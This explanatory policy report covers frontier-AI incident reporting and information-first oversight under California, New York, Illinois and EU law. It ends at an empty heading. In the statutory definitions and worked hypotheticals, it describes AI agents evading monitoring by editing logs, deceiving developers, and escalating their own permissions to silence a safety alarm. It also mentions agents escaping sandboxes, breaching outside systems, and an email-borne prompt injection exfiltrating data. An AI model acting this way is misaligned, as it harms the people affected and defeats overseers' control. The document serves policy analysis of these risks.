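# Government collection of AI risk information as a first step in frontier-model oversight

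## What governments need to know about frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, can afford to train them, and those companies know far more than any government about what the models can do and what has gone wrong with them. Several laws and proposals try to narrow that gap first by requiring developers to hand over information about risk, leaving binding standards, inspections and licences for later.

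"Frontier" can mean the moving edge of the field, so that a model leaves the category as better ones appear, or it can mean any model above a certain level of danger, however old. Toner and Fist drew this distinction after running workshops on the subject for two Washington think tanks in the summer of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from companies, universities and think tanks, uses the second meaning. It defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The definition covers models that only could be dangerous because much of what the paper proposes has to happen before anyone knows whether a particular model is. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning more workable, since uncertainty is greatest at the moving edge.

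A law needs a measurable threshold, and the usual choice is the amount of computation used in training. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets one ten times lower but covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Computation is easy to count and tracks capability fairly well, but it is also easy to game. Toner and Fist point to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into small ones.

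### Why the developer knows first

The developer of a frontier model trains it on an enormous body of text, usually by having it predict what comes next. Because the developer doesn't design each ability, it has to test the model to find out what it has learned. Overall performance improves smoothly with more training, but Anderljung and colleagues describe particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, that seemed to appear suddenly (researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are). Before release, only the company has the model, so the first tests and the first real use both happen there.

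In a case from December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) were testing unreleased models when they separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which then urged a faster move to newer standards that do not share the flaw. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Still, officials learned of a national security matter because two companies chose to look for it and report it.

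People learn more about a model's abilities and flaws after its release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Years after the launch of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one user found a nonsense string that made it malfunction. A developer that monitors how people use its model is well placed to notice such discoveries.

With some earlier technologies, government held more of the knowledge. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work. Private companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power for AI in the United States. The paper adds that companies lack national security expertise. For example, a developer may know that its model can help with a weapon, while an intelligence agency may know who is trying to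 build one.

### The kinds of risk information

Most basically, governments need to know which companies have large training runs planned or under way, and how much computation and what data each run will use. The 2023 order required reports of this sort, along with notice of who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Governments need this information early, because it is easiest to act before a dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, while a small cluster can run it afterwards, and that it is prohibitively hard to verify that a company has deleted every copy.

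Test results show what a finished model can do. Anthropic reports, for example, that its Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. A risk assessment estimates the likely consequences of such a result. If tests show that a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, the assessor has to judge how much this adds to what a determined person could already do without AI, who would have access to the model, and whether the company can release it anyway.

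Governments need to know what safeguards a developer uses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of leaving papers on dangerous biology out of the training data and checking the identity of customers who want the model's more advanced biological skills. Without such details, an official cannot tell whether an alarming test result shows what the public can get out of a model or only what the company's own testers can.

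Internal use is anything a company does with a model in-house, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. For example, a developer might let an unreleased model write code and run experiments for its successor. Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies may never release some models, because they can use them to create intellectual property and sell that instead.

The remaining kinds of information concern events. An incident is a case where a model has caused harm or escaped its intended limits. For example, in February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites a more recent example, the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, to illustrate the risk that such events go unreported.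 A near miss does no harm but easily could have. For example, an AI assistant might read an email containing hidden instructions and begin to send its user's private data to a stranger before a filter stops it. There may be no victim to complain, so the company's own records may be the only evidence of it.

### Four channels to a government

Developers' reports are the obvious source of information about frontier AI, and often the only source for training plans and internal test results, but their weakness is that the companies write them themselves.

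A government can also test models itself. The United States has CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), the centre for advanced AI testing and standards at the standards agency NIST, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, frontier developers already work with both. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and attackers, which no company has. But they need the developer to give them the model, and even a very good test of it will not reveal recent events inside the company.

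Outside assessors are organisations that examine a model or a company's safety practices but belong to neither the company nor the state. Anthropic proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Such an audit can cover internal controls as well as the model. Keeping assessors independent is difficult. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology paper that analyses OpenAI's blueprint line by line, Khan (2026) notes that the company would hire and pay its own auditor. Khan also doubts that outside audits are needed while there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for a government to assess directly.

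The last channel is information from whistleblowing employees, customer complaints, and work published by researchers and journalists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that the nonprofit Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, though Kolt and colleagues observe that it covers only tangible harms from released systems and leaves out near misses. Outsiders may be the main source of information about incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines. The public cannot observe a model that is used only inside the company. If the company does not report incidents and has admitted no outside testers, a government depends on an employee willing to speak.

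### From public data to company secrets

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed an early version of the idea that required almost nothing from companies. Governments would build their own capacity to measure AI repeatedly, much as they track inflation or road traffic, using published research, standard benchmarks and products on the market. The model for this was a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested tracking where large amounts of computing power were in use, as an early warning of who was likely to build highly capable systems.

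A footnote in the paper limits monitoring to what is commercially available. Governments would not seek more company information than an ordinary customer could expect to get, although the paper allows for some confidential sharing about security threats. Under that rule, officials would have seen little of the list above, and no training plans, unpublished test results or information about internal use. Whittlestone and Clark did predict that without better monitoring, the gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen until some new product surprised policymakers and they legislated in a hurry.

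Two years later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Whittlestone co-wrote with Anderljung and others, no longer had that limit. It called for regulators to have "visibility" into development itself through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Visibility is one of the white paper's three building blocks, along with a process for setting safety standards, which comes first on the list, and a means of making companies comply. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could start on standards and visibility straight away, side by side, rather than collecting information first. Only the harsher tools had to wait. Licensing in particular should apply only where there was evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. In a short summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether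 licensing was already warranted.

Toner and Fist proposed that governments first improve their visibility into frontier AI, a step they described as "shovel-ready". Their workshops also considered security rules, mandatory tests and licences, but they found most of these premature because good practice was still developing, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy rules might push developers to build systems that fell outside them. They suggested a registry in which developers would record each frontier model's training computation, the main facts about its data and design, its test results, and the company's risk management and security practices.

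Kolt and colleagues addressed the open question of who should tell what to whom with a scheme that sorts information by recipient. Details of training and planned uses go to government alone, since competitors could exploit them. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards go to government, independent experts, and only those other developers that contribute reports of their own. A government body that receives such reports must be able to keep them secret, understand them and act on them, and must be independent enough to do so impartially. Kolt and colleagues call this capacity a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow. They also doubt that one agency should receive everything, since a report about pathogens may belong with biosecurity specialists and a report about hacking with a cybersecurity agency.

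### The stages of a staged plan

This report uses "staged oversight" to mean introducing these pieces in sequence. A typical plan has four stages: information, standards, independent checks, and the power to restrict or license a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes moving through such a plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the company's proposal. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take, so the company settled on transparency, expecting that the evidence would later help legislators write well-targeted laws. By June 2026 he judged the risks clear enough for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

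Each stage uses what the previous one produces. To set a standard that requires testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, a regulator has to know which tests exist, what results they have produced and where they fail. Developers have much of that experience, so Toner and Fist suggested that companies first report whatever assessments they already run, and that regulators turn these into specific requirements over time.

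Independent assessors need standards to measure against. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposed annual audit would test whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Assessors also need the full original information. If a developer may remove whatever it considers sensitive from its public report, someone has to hold the unredacted version to see what is missing. Khan proposes that developers file it confidentially with a regulator.

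The final stage is the power to restrict. An authority might fine a company after a violation, block a particular release, or require a licence in advance, as governments do for new drugs. Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring licences for development, similar to the special certification that experimental aircraft need before testing. All of these powers depend on the earlier stages. For example, a licence certifies that a model meets a standard, so there must first be a standard and someone competent to judge whether the model meets it.

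Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISSI would eventually test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a release.

The stages also overlap. Khan's main complaint about the OpenAI blueprint is that it reads as a list of duties when it is really a sequence, with some of the slowest work near the end. There is not yet a real pool of qualified auditors for frontier AI, and building one will take years. A government that waits for developers' reports before it starts on the auditors could know that it has a problem long before it has auditors to investigate it.

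## What developers must report under laws now in force

California and the European Union require frontier developers to report dangerous incidents to a government. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have passed and take effect on 1 January 2027.

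The United States has no federal law of this kind, though members of Congress have introduced bills. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews older rules that might apply to an AI incident. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing, with no leak and no harm to investors or customers, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

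### Three state laws with one set of definitions

The state laws are closely similar. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill that would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the version that will take effect comes from the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which repealed the original article and replaced it with one that follows California's wording almost line by line. Illinois borrowed from both states. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

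All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the duties can begin before a model is finished. A *large* frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

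Outsiders can't easily tell which developers are above the computing threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That would leave out Anthropic and Google. Yet Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI companies from the evaluation group METR, treat both as regulated in California, along with OpenAI and xAI. Companies seldom publish their training computation, so a developer may be the only one who knows for certain that the law applies to it. SB 53 partly accounts for this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify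 who is covered.

The duty to report incidents rests on a term that all three laws define in the same way. A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
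4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices.

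For three of the four kinds of incident, harm must already have occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was injured, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some incident categories to events that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's whistleblower protections are slightly broader, because they also cover theft of weights that causes property damage.

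The statutes also don't make clear how much harm the second category requires. On one reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage passes $1 billion. On another, a smaller disaster of the same type would count, such as an engineered pathogen that injures ten people before doctors contain it.

Deception is the only category that can work as an early warning. Suppose an unreleased model doing routine programming for its developer edits its own activity logs so that a monitoring program will miss what it has done. The developer may have to report this even though nobody has been hurt, depending on whether it judges that the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue either way about a few altered log entries. If the model had instead broken out of its test environment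 without deceiving anyone, this category would not apply. Whether the category applies became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The laws differ more in their procedures. The table draws on SB 53; A. 9449; the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

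| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must report incidents | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
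| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Contents | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain description; whether internal use was involved | Same as California | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain description. The state's form also covers internal use |
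| Internal-use summaries (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule that the agency accepts |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Public summary of incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 |
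| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

(CSIS gives Illinois a normal deadline of 15 days, but the enacted text has 72 hours.)

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, but the law doesn't explain whether discovery means the first alarming message or the end of an internal investigation. New York and Illinois remove most of this ambiguity by starting their 72-hour period once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if its engineers are still investigating.

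A developer could meet California's requirements for an incident report with a date, a box ticked for internal use, and a couple of paragraphs. It doesn't have to attach logs, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a recurrence. If it learns more later, it can file an amended report but doesn't have to. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand more information. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where both developers and members of the public can report incidents. The office may review reports from the public but does not have to.

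Every three months, large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even when nothing has gone wrong. These summaries are the only regular source of official information about unreleased models. They give much less detail than the underlying tests, however, and because the duty covers "any" assessment, the company decides how much assessment to do. The laws limit that freedom indirectly by requiring large developers to publish, and comply with, a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage the risks of internal use.

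When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

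Incident reports and internal-use summaries stay largely inside government. Officials can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the names. Johnson (2025), writing for the news site CalMatters, points out that readers will therefore not learn which models were involved. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, so the public has had no official count throughout 2026.

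Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold and had less than $500 million in revenue would break the law by hiding an incident but face no civil penalty under these acts. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

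New York and Illinois, unlike California, require a form of registration. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contact people, and share the cost of running the law through fees. Illinois can penalize a company $1,000 a day for not filing. These sums are small for a frontier developer, but the fees give the agencies a budget that doesn't depend on the legislatures' yearly decisions.

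California and Illinois also protect employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. New York's lawmakers removed similar protections from the RAISE Act before it became final, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

Under all three laws, the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal government creates one that is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report filed with the federal government. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that included independent audits.

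### The European duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", regardless of the providers' revenue. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also designate smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that around fifteen models were between the two thresholds in May 2026. These would come under the European rules but not the American ones.

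Providers have to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report possible corrective measures as well. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
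- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much wider than the American one. A serious injury to one person can qualify, even without any loss of control, and so can discrimination that injures nobody. But people can read the definition in quite different ways.

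The word "indirectly" has no obvious limit. If a user talks to a chatbot every night for months and ends up in hospital with severe depression, the harm is serious. The developer will point to everything else in the user's life, but a regulator might still see a causal link. The definition also concerns AI *systems*, meaning finished products, while Article 55 binds the company that made the *model* inside. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a small software firm and the tool harms a patient, somebody has to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in what the firm built around it, and the model's developer may not hear about the case.

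On a strict reading, the Act doesn't require developers to report events that have not yet hurt anyone. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment and is caught an hour later, or a thief steals model weights but hasn't used them, the event has not "led to" any of the listed harms. A broader reading would require a report of the theft by counting it as serious harm to the developer's property. That is the right result, though harm to property seems an odd reason for it.

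Official guidance has not yet settled these points. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on serious incidents, covers the separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for medical devices or hiring, and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies under both duties to align their procedures where possible. That is sensible, but the Commission has not promised to interpret "serious incident" the same way for both.

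Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to show developers how to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other adequate means that it does. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission warns such companies to expect more requests for information and access to their models.

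The Code sets a deadline for an initial report according to the kind of harm:

| Kind of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious breach of cybersecurity, such as the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious injury or illness, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment | 15 days |

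The second row fills part of the gap in the Act. Companies that sign the Code agree to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if no one has been hurt. The table still has no separate row for an escape that engineers contain in time. The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects a causal link.

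A European report has to contain far more than a Californian one. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items. The initial report covers the first seven: the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The other two take longer. They are an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and any related pattern the company has seen while monitoring the model, which can include data on near misses. This is one of the few mandatory reports that cover near misses, and it is required only after a serious incident.

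The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years. If it doesn't yet know something, it records that fact and fills in the answer later.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give customers, users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. When a model is built into thousands of other companies' products, its developer may first learn of an injury through these channels.

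The Commission published a standard form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). It also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm act legal compares this to European data-protection law, under which a company that reports a leak is not automatically penalised, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice. The firm also notes that the form, oddly, has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

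Besides reporting failures, signatories must send the AI Office a report before they place a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that this report covers the model's characteristics, the company's risk assessment and its safeguards. California has no equivalent, since developers there publish summaries for the public and can do so on the day of release.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the interval as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order a recall. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of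 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's limit for one violation.

### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest to the laws above. It requires companies with very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for monitoring safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in California. However, the duty covers a company's general risk management, and there is no 15-day or 72-hour deadline for reporting a particular incident. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

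China's rules focus on services and networks. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to file a security assessment and details of their algorithms with the authorities. Separate rules from November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the table of American laws. But the incident-reporting rules would probably not apply if a model deceived its developer without disrupting a network or exposing data.

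Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 carries no penalties. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and issue guidance. Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, and the AI Security Institute relied on agreements with developers for access to their models. Australia's government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 set them aside in favour of existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. Those laws include a duty to report serious leaks of personal data, whether or not AI was involved.

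### One injury under two procedures

A hypothetical example shows how the Californian and European rules work in practice. A large Californian developer sells a frontier model that operates customers' equipment as an agent. A cold-storage warehouse near Rotterdam uses it to schedule maintenance on an ammonia cooling system. The warehouse manager has blocked the agent from changing any alarm settings.

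On Monday 1 March 2027 the agent is behind schedule. It finds a way to give itself more permissions and silences an alarm that keeps interrupting the work. Ammonia leaks, and a worker suffers serious lung damage. The warehouse calls the developer on Wednesday 3 March. On Friday 5 March the developer's engineers read the logs and see that the agent got around the manager's block.

Under California's SB 53, the developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. That depends on whether the bodily injury resulted from a "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. Its definition of catastrophic risk does include evading the control of a "user", and the manager was a user, so the case for reporting looks fairly strong. The company's lawyers might argue that a badly configured permission system is an ordinary software fault. The injury happened in the Netherlands, but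 that doesn't obviously help the company, because the reporting duty covers any critical safety incident involving the developer's frontier models and the text sets no geographical limit.

If forty other warehouses use the agent with the same permission system, six of them in California, another worker could be hurt at any moment. The developer therefore has 24 hours, until Saturday 6 March, to alert an appropriate authority. The law doesn't specify the Office of Emergency Services for urgent warnings, so this may well be a fire department or a workplace-safety agency. The office must also receive its report by 20 March if the developer counts from the day its engineers read the logs. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and a note that internal use was not involved. If the model also operates in New York and Illinois, those states must have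 their reports by Monday 8 March. The injury might then appear in California's public summary for 2028, without the name of the developer or the model.

Under the European procedure, serious harm to a person's health must be reported whether or not anyone lost control. A careful developer would count from the warehouse's call on 3 March, when it had reason to suspect that its model was involved. The initial report would then be due by 18 March, or by 13 March if the worker had died. The report goes to the AI Office, with a copy to the Dutch authorities where appropriate. It covers the injury, the chain of events, the logs as evidence, and what the company has done so far, such as switching off the agent's access to alarms everywhere.

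If the developer files on the last day, updates are due on 15 April and 13 May. If by 20 May it has retrained the model, fixed the permission system and confirmed that all the warehouses have the new version, the final report is due by 19 July. The report has to explain why the agent treated the alarm as an obstacle, which instructions and inputs led it to do so, and why the block failed. If the company's monitoring showed the agent silencing alarms at two other warehouses in February, with no leak either time, those near misses belong in the report too.

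If the agent had not gotten around the block but had misread a pressure sensor and told the worker that a pipe was safe to open, causing the same injuries, all the European deadlines would still apply. In California, the developer would have nothing to report because there would have been no loss of control.

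## The case for collecting information first

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li how California should govern the most capable AI models. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues call incident reporting "a critical first step" toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulation, and most of their other recommendations are also ways of producing evidence. However, they take no position on any bill and present their principles as a package with no fixed order.

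Bommasani and colleagues sum up the approach as "trust but verify". The government relies on developers' expertise, because nobody else understands the models as well, but ensures that independent parties can check what developers report. Bommasani and colleagues regard transparency as a means to accountability that is often insufficient, so they also discuss legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Some companies' terms of service forbid safety research and let the company ban anyone who does it.

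SB 53 became law that autumn, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described it as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. A year later Singer led a larger team in writing *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, on how to put such laws into practice. They too call SB 53 "a critical first step", and they say it shouldn't be the last. California still has to build independent evaluation, make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

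John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). AEI usually prefers markets to regulation, but Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. All these writers want the law to compel disclosure, but for now they would mostly let developers decide how to manage the risks they disclose.

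### The knowledge gap

A government that writes safety rules for frontier models has to learn many of the relevant facts from the companies it means to regulate. The California report, for example, appeared in draft in March 2025, and the final version in June added evidence that models were getting closer to helping novices make weapons. Much of that evidence came from documents that developers had chosen to publish. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If the companies had not published these findings, California's advisers would have had much less evidence.

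Voluntary publication left large gaps. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed publicly. The average score was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for safeguards against them, and 15 percent for the effects of models after release. These scores predate the laws now in force and are only a rough guide to what officials need, since a developer could score well and still omit the most important test result.

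The California report uses tobacco and oil to show what can happen when an industry keeps such knowledge private. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. An engineer later warned the institute's task force that climate change could bring world economic growth to a halt. Six months after that warning, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

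These cases fit the argument imperfectly. Independent scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the oil companies' climate projections matched those of academics, so governments could have learned enough from public research to act. There is no public research on an unreleased AI model, so the gap between what the company knows and what the government can learn is wider than it was for cigarettes, and a duty to report would do more to close it. But a government can have the facts for years and do little with them. American cigarette packs carried no federal warning until 1966, and that warning was a single, mildly worded line.

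### The evidence dilemma

A government has to decide what to do about AI risks while it is still learning about them. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on thin evidence may produce rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. Experts disagree widely about how long a government can safely wait. Bommasani and colleagues report that some think large-scale harm from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks or loss of control is decades away, while others think it could come within months.

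Supporters of collecting information first want governments to gather evidence while they wait to regulate further. Without a duty to report, officials get evidence when a company chooses to publish it or when something goes badly wrong. Suppose officials don't know how often AI agents get around their operators' controls. A year of incident reports might reveal three cases or three hundred, and a sensible legislature would respond very differently to each. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that with SB 53, the state chose disclosure over restrictions on capability because it believed disclosure would create the "information infrastructure" for later policy.

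Collecting information first still delays safeguards, and harm can occur before they are in place. One of the California report's own examples is the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government took nearly a decade to require belts in new cars, against opposition from the industry. Bommasani and colleagues think society has "just a fraction of the time" to settle the rules for AI. So the case for collecting first is strongest when reports can arrive faster than the danger grows, and it doesn't include a test for when a government has collected enough.

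By November 2026 this had become a practical problem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that had been hypothetical a year earlier were now serious and documented. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They still present the dilemma as unresolved, whereas Amodei had decided five months earlier that the evidence was good enough for binding rules.

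### Cost and reversibility

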